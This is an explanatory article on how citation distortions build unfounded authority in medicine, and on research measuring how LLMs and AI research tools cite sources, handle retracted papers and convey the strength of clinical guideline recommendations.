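Beta-amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many specialists came to believe that it also builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces how that happened.

He searched PubMed for English-language papers on the subject, examined 766 of them and found 242 that discussed the claim. From each he copied every statement about it and every reference given in support. He sorted the papers into those with original data on patients' muscle, reviews, experiments on cells or animals, and others. He also marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers. He then built a network with papers as points and 675 citations as arrows between them.

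Greenberg then ran an algorithm like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The ten papers it ranked as most authoritative all supported the claim, but only four had original data on it. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The four papers lacked figures on how many fibres were affected, and their chemical tests could not reliably distinguish beta-amyloid from the larger protein it is cut from.

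The first process he describes is citation bias. Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical ones received about two each. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones, one of which it never cited again, although it cited other original data on beta-amyloid 104 times.

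Such bias can be unintentional. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher who studies children's language problems recalls leaving a twin study with contrary results out of talks for a year or two, despite having worked with its authors.

The second process is amplification, in which support for a claim grows through papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations increased sevenfold, to 636, and the number of chains of supportive citations grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 chains. Four reviews by one research group were part of 95% of all the chains.

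The 777-fold increase is weaker evidence of distortion than the lopsided citation of the ten data papers, because citation chains multiply in any field that relies on reviews, whether or not its claims are sound. For example, if ten papers cite a review and the review cites four data papers, those 14 citations create 40 two-step chains from a paper to the data.

Greenberg calls the third process invention. One paper proposed that certain amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Twenty-seven papers addressed this timing, using 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that contained nothing about it. Other authors cited a study as confirming the main claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Seven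 papers listed conference abstracts as if they were full articles.

The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. The US National Institutes of Health released nine of the 27 proposals Greenberg requested, and eight of those nine contained citation bias or invention.

He studied a single claim in his own specialty, so the case can't show how common such histories are. He also didn't test whether the claim is true. In *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) put inflammation before degeneration in the order of events. He also simulated a network in which every supportive statement acknowledged the critical evidence as well, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities. This is hardly surprising, because the simulation gave those papers many new citations by design.

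### How often people misreport their sources

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared about 32,000 references with the claims attached to them. An estimated 16.9% of the claims were wrong in some way (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%). In 8.0% the error was major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. A minor error might be reporting 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Amplification starts with secondary quotations, in which an author cites a paper that was only passing on someone else's finding. These made up another 5.3%.

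The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the rate at about one in four, and that figure still circulates, but the drop since then comes from a change in method. When the two researchers recalculated their old result with the new method, it fell to 17.0%. Individual studies vary so widely that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

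Even at the lower of these rates, errors accumulate as claims pass from paper to paper. If each citation in a chain has an independent 8% chance of a major error, a chain of five has a 34% chance (1 − 0.92⁵) of containing at least one.

### Which papers AI systems cite

LLMs asked for references tend to name highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real references supplied by ten models had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, while the medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100. Earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues, summarised in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), showed the same preference, along with one for prestigious journals. A high citation count is partly a sign of quality, because doctors cite landmark trials for good reason. But in Greenberg's network, the four heavily cited data papers were weak, and a system that favoured citation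 counts would have chosen them over the six that contradicted them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also drop criticism in *Citing Less Critically*. They removed about 64,000 citation sentences from 1,746 computer science papers and had six LLMs fill each gap, using the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side. Another LLM then classified every sentence. The human authors contrasted their work with the cited paper, or disagreed with it, in 19% of the sentences, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. Depending on the model, 12.5% to 31.1% of the critical sentences became supportive, while only 3.6% to 7.6% of the supportive sentences became critical.

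Part of this shift is unavoidable, because the missing sentence may have been the only sign that the author disagreed with anyone. But this doesn't explain why five of the six models also wrote more supportive sentences than the human authors did. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference.

The LLMs largely avoided the human bias toward citing oneself or a direct collaborator. Such citations made up 7% to 10% of the human authors' citations that Liu and colleagues could trace, and at most 1.6% of the LLMs'. This could be an advantage in a field like the one Greenberg studied, where one group's reviews dominated the discussion.

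A second chatbot may not help a reader find what the first one left out. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly showed 11 models from three companies a random 30 of 120 machine-learning papers and asked for a short text citing at most ten. The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, shuffled dates and no citation counts. The 12 papers each model cited most received 23% to 30% of its citations, against 15.6% expected by chance, and most models never cited several papers that they had seen about 30 times. The models largely cited the same papers most, even across companies.

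Eight human experts given some of the same lists showed no such shared preference, though one of them did most of the work. The experiment covered only one topic. It also did not rate the papers' quality, so the ones the models chose may have been better. Even so, agreement among several models is weak evidence that they have found the right studies, because they tend to leave out the same papers.

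### Whether the source supports the claim

A reader can check an AI report by following its links, but a working link to a page on the right topic may not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program extracted each claim with its link and tested whether the link worked. An LLM then judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the claim.

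For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. The pages supported the claims less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. For one open model, the figure was only 24%.

More searching made this worse. The researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make:

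| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Throughout, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant, so a reader who checked only links and relevance would not have noticed a problem.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models fail to track which fact came from which page. The scoring may also contribute. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that wrote longer passages could lose marks for sentences the citation was not meant to cover. A claim also failed if the judge was uncertain, so "unsupported" does not always mean false. Comparing the figures with the human error rate of 17% is risky for these reasons, and also because the questions were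 general rather than medical and nobody applied the same judge to human writing. Still, a fall from 79% to 17% under the same scoring rules is too large to dismiss.

A deep research system typically passes information through several LLM agents. One searches and summarises, another writes notes, and a third assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where errors enter by checking each agent's output against only the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, extracts from single documents were faulty in 3.8% of cases, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries of several documents and 70.8% of sentences in the research notes. The faults included missing citations as well as unsupported statements.

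The orchestrator relies on the notes instead of the sources, so the notes have much the same role as the reviews in Greenberg's network. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources and told it not to use uncited material, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

These systems can also give too much weight to a single source. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes tests in which one plausible but misleading document often led an agent to a false conclusion, even on tasks it had previously solved and when the correct answer could still be recovered from the other records.

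### References to papers that do not exist

A fabricated reference makes a claim look supported by a study that nobody did. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for such references in 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they compared the details of each reference with the record for its identifier, then searched four databases for the titles that looked suspicious. Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 matched no existing publication.

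In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277. Review articles, which other authors are especially likely to cite, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. In one paper on surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, though the invented references named real urologists and fitted the topic.

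The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have appeared. But Practical Neurology notes that the audit could not establish the cause, and paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may account for some of the increase. The true number of fabricated references is probably higher, because the audit covered only open-access papers and references with a PubMed identifier. The researchers estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated, but did not estimate how many they missed.

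Fabricated references are alarming but still rare, at about one in 24,000 over the whole period. In the studies pooled by Baethge and Jergas, roughly one reference in 12 pointed to a real paper that did not support the claim. These major quotation errors are harder to detect because someone has to read the cited paper, whereas a database search can expose an invented title.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

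A journal that retracts a paper is warning readers not to rely on it. A system that gives a retracted trial the same standing as a sound one has missed the clearest available sign that the trial is weak.

People miss retractions too. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Gracia also estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training LLMs, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that the collection doesn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools, and an AI model made most of the study's judgments, but Gracia reports checks of the estimates' accuracy.

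Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The models described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They often explained that the text contained no sign of a retraction, which suggests that they relied only on the abstract they were given. They seldom called a valid paper retracted.

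Web access helps AI tools avoid citing retracted papers, but not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools about the topics of 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. The tools included a retracted paper in their overviews, without a warning, in 13% (Microsoft Copilot) to 53% (SciSpace) of cases. When asked directly about each paper, ChatGPT 5 did best, answering every question correctly for eight of the 15. None of the three tools marketed for research did so for any paper. The ranking of the tools is uncertain because the study covered only 15 papers. Ten of these were among the most cited retracted papers ever, so they were unusually easy to come across.

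The wording of a question also matters. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek which study had reached the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in about 60% of those. Because the questions pointed to the retracted papers, ChatGPT-4o was right to find them, but it should have mentioned the retraction every time. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

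*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for this problem:

retraction-aware score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all papers cited as support)

A report that relies on one retracted paper among 50 supporting references scores 0.98. Because retractions are rare, a system that never checks for them might still average 0.998. The score becomes informative on disputed topics, where retractions cluster. Like counting studies in a search, it weights all references equally, so a retracted trial that supplies most of the evidence lowers the score no more than one mentioned in passing.

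According to an extract on beSpacific, *MIT Technology Review* asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers in 2025. Each tool cited between five and 18 of the papers without mentioning a retraction, and some of the companies have since made changes. Tay reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers. However, users can still upload an old PDF that has no retraction notice.

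An experiment on European law suggests that missing labels are a large part of the problem. Gracia showed five models an original passage and its official correction and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the correction 53% of the time, close to chance. With dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. The labels made the answer obvious, so the result shows only that the models use such information when they have it.

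A retracted finding can still be true. In Gracia's matches, journals gave plagiarism as the reason for retraction in 11% of cases and errors or unreliable results in 27%. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that ChatGPT described claims from retracted papers as likely, partly true or consistent with research almost two thirds of the time. Some of those answers may have been right, because other studies can support the same claim.

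### The feedback loop

AI could speed up the process Greenberg described. Suppose a chatbot overstates a weak finding and a researcher pastes its sentence into the introduction of a paper. Another AI system later retrieves that paper and cites it as a further source for the claim. The evidence for each link in this loop is uneven:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An AI summary overstates a finding | Experiments by Peters and Chin-Yee and others | Measured |
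| The text enters a published paper | Fabricated references in journals | Indirect, since their cause is unproven |
| Another AI system retrieves the paper | AI tools retrieve retracted papers | Likely, but not measured for AI-written summaries |
| The next summary strengthens the claim | Repeated paraphrasing by LLMs | Measured in the laboratory, with mixed results |
| The claim gains authority over many rounds | A simulation of citation choices | Conjecture |

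The fourth link is weaker than people often assume. When Belem and colleagues tested repeated paraphrasing, it kept making radiology sentences sound more certain, but it had little further effect on scientific findings after the first round. Models also make some claims more tentative, so the loop might reduce the differences between claims without raising confidence overall.

Alemohammad and colleagues came closest to testing the last link. They added papers written by eight of the models to the pool, 120 at a time, until the original papers made up only a twelfth of it. The originals then received 15.6% of the citations, nearly twice their share of the pool. The models' shared preference stayed steady over repeated rounds. But the models saw a random selection of papers, so being cited did not make a paper more visible, as it can in a real search engine. The researchers also measured only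 which papers the models cited, not what the models wrote about them. None of these studies followed an actual claim through the whole cycle.

Errors might also return through training data, since developers train new models on published text. The evidence for this is weaker still. Gracia predicted that a model trained on a legal dataset full of uncorrected errors would favour the erroneous passages more than its base model did, but found that it did not.

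### Automated citation checks

AI could also expose distortions that human readers have left uncorrected for decades. Greenberg had to read hundreds of papers to map one claim, which is why such maps are rare. *Micropublications* proposes that authors record their claims and supporting sources in a machine-readable form, so that anyone could trace a statement back to its data. LLMs may make this possible for papers written in ordinary prose. The automated checker used by Hirsch and colleagues agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences (κ = 0.62), not far below the annotators' agreement with each other (κ = 0.71). The *Lancet* audit covered 97.1 million references, more than any team of people could have looked up.

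Checkers raise false alarms. Suppose one catches 90% of major quotation errors and passes 90% of sound citations. Among 1,000 citations with 80 major errors, it flags 72 of the errors and 92 sound citations, so more than half its warnings are wrong. An editor might accept this, because reading 164 sources is much less work than reading 1,000.

However, a checker that flags nearly everything is useless. When Thelwall asked models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97% of the articles it judged from each of eight journals. A manual check of 30 articles found two plausible cases. Chatbots also do badly at identifying retracted papers in a reference list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots were often wrong and gave different results for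 the same prompt. A retraction database is a better tool for this.

Comparing each claim with its cited source would have exposed the invented facts in Greenberg's network, such as the hypothesis restated as a certainty. It would have missed most of the amplification, because the cited reviews did make those claims. To detect amplification, a program would have to follow each chain of citations back to a paper with data. Citation bias is harder to detect, because every citation may be accurate while relevant studies are missing. The program would have to search for the missing original studies and judge whether they were strong enough to matter.

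## From evidence to clinical guidelines

Few doctors have time to assess the studies behind every treatment they prescribe, so they rely on clinical guidelines, in which panels of experts turn evidence into advice. A panel can correct a finding that a review has overstated, but it can also give firm advice based on weak evidence.

### How a panel reaches a recommendation

Many panels use GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework, a list of questions to answer before voting. Certainty of evidence is only one of several considerations. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on food allergy in children, lists what its panel considered: how serious the problem is, how large the benefits and harms are, how certain the evidence is, what patients value, what the treatment costs, and whether it would be fair, acceptable and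 feasible.

The *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline for the Assessment and Management* of low back pain describes how its panel moved from evidence to recommendations. Before each of seven online meetings, the panel members read the evidence and submitted their judgments through a survey. At the meeting, a methodologist presented the key evidence and the panel went through the criteria one by one. If discussion didn't settle a judgment, the panel decided it by a vote with a 60% threshold and recorded differing views. The members then voted on the recommendation.

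A finished recommendation has two labels, one for the certainty of the evidence and one for the strength of the advice. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of failing lung transplants explains that a strong recommendation ("we recommend") means almost all informed patients would follow the advice. A weak or conditional one ("we suggest") means most would but a substantial number would not, so the doctor should take time to find out what the patient wants.

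High-certainty evidence doesn't always lead to a strong recommendation. Suppose large trials show with high certainty that a drug prolongs life by three weeks but causes severe nausea. Some patients would take it and others would refuse, so a guideline panel should make only a weak recommendation.

Because so much depends on judgment, a panel member with a financial interest in a treatment could sway the result. WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee* refers developers to a handbook that requires them to manage experts' conflicts of interest. The Guidelines International Network (GIN), an association of guideline developers, has extended such rules to AI. Its checklist, described in *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues, 2026), asks members to declare any financial interest in AI tools that the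 panel might use and suggests keeping people with significant conflicts out of the choice of tools. Two of the checklist's authors disclose that they work for, and own shares in, a company that sells software for evidence reviews.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE discourages strong recommendations when certainty is low or very low, but it allows five exceptions. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes them as situations in which the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, give an example of each:

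| Situation | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|
| The illness is life-threatening and the treatment may help | For amphotericin, a toxic drug, over a milder one in a life-threatening fungal infection |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | Against injecting anaesthetic behind the eye for cataract surgery |
| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For antibiotics over surgery or radiotherapy in a lymphoma linked to stomach bacteria |
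| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be riskier or costlier | Against thyroid hormones for adults with a mildly underactive thyroid |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm could be catastrophic | Against combining two kinds of anti-clotting drug in chronic coronary disease |

Panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence far more often than these exceptions allow. Yao and colleagues examined 12 guidelines from the main US heart associations and 69 from the American Society of Clinical Oncology. In the heart guidelines, 232 of the 504 recommendations based on low-quality evidence (46%) were strong, as were 122 of 404 (30%) in the cancer guidelines. Only 66 of these 354 strong recommendations (19%) fitted one of the exceptions.

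A recommendation outside the exceptions can still be good advice. Few people would object to one such recommendation, that doctors calculate each patient's risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. But readers couldn't tell from the word "strong" how well anyone had tested the advice.

*Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent large count, covering 309 guidelines that 23 US medical societies issued between 2019 and 2023. Of 2,303 strong recommendations, 73% were not based on evidence rated as strong. That figure is a little unfair because it includes 772 strong recommendations based on moderate evidence, which GRADE does not discourage. The other 918 (40% of all strong recommendations) were based on weak, very weak or unrated evidence, or on no evidence.

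The World Health Organization (WHO) has also based strong recommendations on weak evidence. According to *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, 160 of the 289 strong recommendations (55%) in its GRADE-based guidelines from 2007 to 2012 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. The WHO's handbook now has a chapter on when such recommendations are justified.

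LLMs played little or no part in this. An AI system that repeats "we recommend" word for word can therefore pass on a mismatch that the panel created.

### Drafting and updating with AI

Guideline developers already use AI for routine work. About 70 developers, researchers and others attended a 2026 workshop in Australia. *AI in Guidelines*, a summary from the country's medical research council (NHMRC), lists tasks such as taking minutes, removing duplicate records, helping with screening and watching for new studies. Participants wanted people to treat AI output as a draft and sign it off.

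AI can also suggest what a guideline should cover. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions*, researchers working on an allergy guideline used LLMs and other AI methods to propose questions. The panel's final list had 39 questions, including six its members had not thought of.

Other systems draft the recommendations. One, Quicker, searches PubMed, selects studies, applies GRADE and writes a recommendation in 20 to 40 minutes with a single human reviewer, according to *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*. Two studies from 2026 tested more closely whether AI gives recommendations the right strength, by comparing AI drafts with a panel's decisions.

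In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the full text of 52 papers on hernias that form beside a surgical opening in the abdomen. They told it to apply GRADE to nine questions from a 2017 European guideline. Its recommendations largely matched the guideline panel's on five or six of the nine (the paper's text and table give different counts). For example, it recommended synthetic mesh to prevent hernias after one type of operation and advised against repair with stitches alone.

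The disagreements arose where the evidence was poorest. The panel made no recommendation on whether to leave a hernia with few symptoms alone or whether keyhole surgery is better than open surgery. GPT-5.1 made weak recommendations for watching and for keyhole surgery in suitable patients. These are defensible, since GRADE allows weak recommendations on very uncertain evidence. But the model also strongly recommended against one collagen mesh, on which the panel stayed neutral, because hernias had often returned in a long-term series of patients. A single series is little support for a strong recommendation, unless the case fits one of GRADE's exceptions.

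The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt included the 2017 guideline. The researchers told the model not to copy the guideline's conclusions, but they had no way to tell whether it had reached them independently. They had also chosen the 52 papers, so the test did not cover searching or screening.

Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, avoided that problem by asking models to predict an update that nobody outside the committee had seen. In August 2025 they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high the 2021 version of a German-language guideline on T-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and let them search the web. The official revision appeared in October with 30 substantive changes. With half a point for partly matching a change, o4-mini-high scored 40% and Gemini 36.7%. A doctor who didn't know which model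 had written which draft gave them similar scores.

Missing a change isn't always an error, because another competent committee might have made different changes. The drafts' treatment of evidence is more worrying, because both models described modest effects as practice-changing, and Gemini often presented early-phase results as standard care. The committee, by contrast, listed some new treatments as alternatives to the old ones and reserved experimental ones for trials. The models also described drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard, although the guideline was for German-speaking countries.

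The model o4-mini-high cited 12 studies that did not exist. It reported 11 of 13 trial results correctly in the first half of its draft but only 5 of 13 in the second half. These numbers are small. Both models are also old now, so newer ones may well do better.

The same models did much better on narrower tasks. When Knauer and colleagues gave leading models only the names of 80 well-known cancer trials and asked for details such as the number of participants and the main result, the best score was 99.2%. They then had Gemini look for errors in 28 guidelines updated that year and had o4-mini-high filter its list. People confirmed a median of 16.5 errors of form per guideline, such as typos and inconsistencies. The models also found a few clinically important errors, including an invalid scoring formula and a wrong definition of a cancer stage. Human authors and editors had missed all of these.

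### What guideline bodies allow

GIN permits AI at every stage of guideline work but expects people to remain responsible for it. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines International Network*, set out eight principles: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. Additionality means that AI should do something people could not do as well or as efficiently without it.

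GIN's checklist turns the principles into 49 items. If a panel uses AI to rate certainty, it should record which parts of the rating the AI helped with and how someone checked them. It should also state which parts of a recommendation came from people and which from AI. Marques-Cruz and colleagues applied the checklist to one guideline that was mostly finished. The guideline met 14 items and failed 11, and 18 did not apply. Nobody has yet tested whether using the checklist improves a guideline.

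The GRADE Working Group is building its own tool, GRADErater, which Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-enabled GRADE*. The first version applies decision rules drawn from official GRADE guidance, and the developers plan to add generative AI later. They require human oversight and had not yet sought the working group's formal approval when they wrote. The tool rates certainty but does not decide what to recommend. Guyatt thinks weighing certainty against values, costs, feasibility and equity is still well beyond AI.

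The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends treatments to the health service in England. Its *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) applies to companies and others who submit evidence to NICE. They may use AI where it has demonstrable value, but they must declare it, explain their choice of method and report what people contributed. They remain accountable for the content. NICE says AI should add to human work, not replace it, and considers it especially risky to use AI to estimate how treatments compare.

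In its plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE aims to halve the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030. It also promises a best-practice framework for AI methods by March 2027, while tests of AI for literature reviews still await copyright approval. Sonabend-Friend (2026), in *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, lists possibilities that go further, including simulated committees and systematic reviews done entirely without human intervention. These ideas are still under study, but adopting them would be hard to reconcile with the 2024 position.

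WHO has published less on AI in guidelines specifically. WHO's *Guidance on using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (2025) requires all staff and contractors to use AI responsibly, safely and ethically. The WHO discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* describes AI as an aid to human judgment. None of the additional chapters listed for WHO's guideline handbook is about AI.

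### A health report with missing sources

Some official health advice is issued without going through a guideline panel. In May 2025 the US government's Make America Healthy Again Commission, chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children with more than 500 references. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. One was a paper on anxiety in teenagers, and the epidemiologist listed as its first author said she had not written it. The report also cited a real review of antidepressants to support a claim about psychotherapy, which the review had not covered. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government issued a corrected version.

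The missing papers and the corrections are well established, but AI's part is less clear. The Washington Post found the text "oaicite", a marker left by OpenAI's software, in the web addresses of some references. This is strong evidence that someone used an OpenAI product to gather at least part of the list. An AI system may well have invented the missing papers, since LLMs are known to do this, but the marker doesn't prove it. The marker also doesn't support the further allegation that AI wrote parts of the report. The White House press secretary did not say whether anyone had used AI. The misuse of the antidepressant review could easily have been a human mistake.

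### Whether panels restore lost distinctions

Panels have a clear advantage over an AI summary because the GRADE process makes them consider the certainty of the evidence before they decide what to advise. The lymphoma committee kept as options some treatments that the models had presented as the new standard, and the hernia panel made no recommendation where it thought the evidence was too poor. In both cases, people preserved a distinction between strong and weak findings that an AI draft had blurred.

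However, the figures on strong recommendations show that panels often remove such distinctions themselves. *When probiotics guidelines differ* explains that panels can also reach different conclusions when they apply GRADE to the same evidence, for instance because they disagree about whether a small effect matters to patients.

A panel also depends on the review it receives. Members who know the field might remember a large trial that an AI search missed, but they are less likely to notice when a model gives the wrong risk-of-bias rating to a study they have never read.

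None of these studies directly tested whether panels catch such errors. Researchers could test this by giving similar panels the same evidence table, inflating one certainty rating in half the copies, and comparing the recommendations. Until then, the best reason to value panels is that they usually publish the certainty of the evidence next to the advice. A reader who sees "strong recommendation, low certainty" can tell that the two don't match. But readers can't make this check for the 465 strong recommendations in the US study (20%) that had no evidence behind them or no rating of it.

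### Asking a chatbot instead

A doctor who asks a chatbot what to do may never see a guideline's labels for the strength of a recommendation and the quality of its evidence. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's answers reflect those labels. They wrote a short patient case for each of the 59 recommendations in four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps. In December 2025 they gave the cases to GPT-5.2 and asked for the best management according to current guidelines. Three specialists judged whether each answer matched the guideline's content and whether its wording suited both labels.

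The content matched in 54 cases (91.5%), and the wording was suitable in 44 (74.6%). The wording suited 38 of the 44 strong recommendations (86.4%) but only 5 of the 15 weak ones (33.3%). These add up to 43, not 44, so the paper has a counting error. The wording suited 8 of the 18 recommendations based on low-quality evidence.

The overall score of 74.6% makes the model look better at this than it was. If only the strength of a recommendation counted, a system that worded every answer firmly would also score 44 out of 59, because it would be right about all 44 strong recommendations and wrong about all 15 weak ones. If the ten unsuitable answers to weak recommendations were all too firm, about one in five of GPT-5.2's firm answers concerned a weak recommendation, and a doctor could not have told which ones from the wording.

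When Maida and colleagues asked the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, its wording was suitable in 56 of the 59 cases. At most three strong recommendations were worded unsuitably, so the model wasn't hedging everything. It could apparently find or infer the ratings but didn't use them unless asked.

The specialists knew the official ratings when they judged the wording, which could have influenced them, although they agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.91). The test covered only one model and one field of medicine, with a single answer per case. Real patients are more complicated, and answers might follow guidelines less closely when a doctor's question doesn't mention them.

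The study suggests that doctors who asked a chatbot usually received the panel's choice of treatment, but often not its warning that other choices were reasonable. Losing that warning is serious when the recommendation is weak, because the panel then expects the doctor to discuss the options with the patient.

Nobody knows how often this happens. Some doctors who ask a chatbot also check the guideline. Medical answer engines may show the ratings more often than general chatbots do, but the audits described earlier did not measure the two separately.

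Guideline publishers could help AI systems keep the labels. NICE plans to store its guidance as structured, machine-readable content, so that other software can retrieve individual recommendations. If each one were labelled with its strength and the certainty of its evidence, an AI system would not have to infer these from the wording. The system might still not show the labels to the doctor, but NICE already requires a licence from anyone who wants to use its content for AI, so it could make displaying them a condition.

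## Safeguards and how well they work

The easiest safeguard is to add an instruction to the prompt, but results are mixed. Added instructions improved the wording of GPT-5.2's guideline advice and made models less susceptible to spin, but one that contained an evidence hierarchy made DeepSeek V3 less accurate. Other safeguards build the assessment of evidence strength into the software or assign it to a person.

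### Ranking studies by strength

*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranks articles by strength as well as by relevance to the question. It takes the 15 most relevant PubMed articles, scores them in three analyses and passes one to four of them to an LLM, which writes the answer.

The reliability analysis gives each article 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. An LLM then answers questions about the study's methods, including randomisation, missing data and blinding.

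The heterogeneity analysis removes articles that disagree with the rest. For each possible answer to the question, an LLM labels every article as supporting it (1), opposing it (0) or irrelevant. The system then calculates τ², the variance between studies, by the DerSimonian and Laird method, and repeats the calculation without each article in turn:

Δ = (τ² − τ² without the article) / τ²

If Δ reaches a set limit, the system drops the article unless its reliability score is high enough.

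The applicability analysis compares the article's population, treatment and outcomes with the patient in the question. The final ranking score is the square of the reliability score times the applicability score.

The heterogeneity analysis has a serious weakness because it gives every article the same variance. Sun and colleagues do this because many articles don't report a standard error. In the earlier example, three small trials found a benefit and one large trial found none, so their labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0. With a variance of 0.05 for each, τ² is 0.20. Without the large trial, τ² falls to zero, so that trial's Δ is 1, the highest possible value. Without one of the small trials, τ² rises to 0.28, so Δ is −0.42. The system therefore treats the large trial as the outlier, and only a good reliability score can offset this. Sun and colleagues don't list sample size among the factors in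 that score. This part of the method is close to vote counting, although it uses a formula from meta-analysis.

Sun and colleagues report an improvement in accuracy of up to 11.4%. This appears to refer to Llama-3.0-8B, a small model, which answered 44.0% of 300 medical exam questions correctly with META-RAG and 32.6% with retrieved articles in random order. It scored 38.7% with no articles, so META-RAG improved on that by only 5.3 percentage points. The 32.6% is also doubtful, because the paper lists the same four scores for random order on two different exams, which suggests a copying error.

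A larger test with 5,000 questions is more reliable. Qwen2.5-32B scored 62.1% without articles, 60.3% with articles in random order and 64.3% when META-RAG sorted them. Sun and colleagues expect little or no gain for models such as GPT-4o-mini, which already answer over 90% of such questions correctly.

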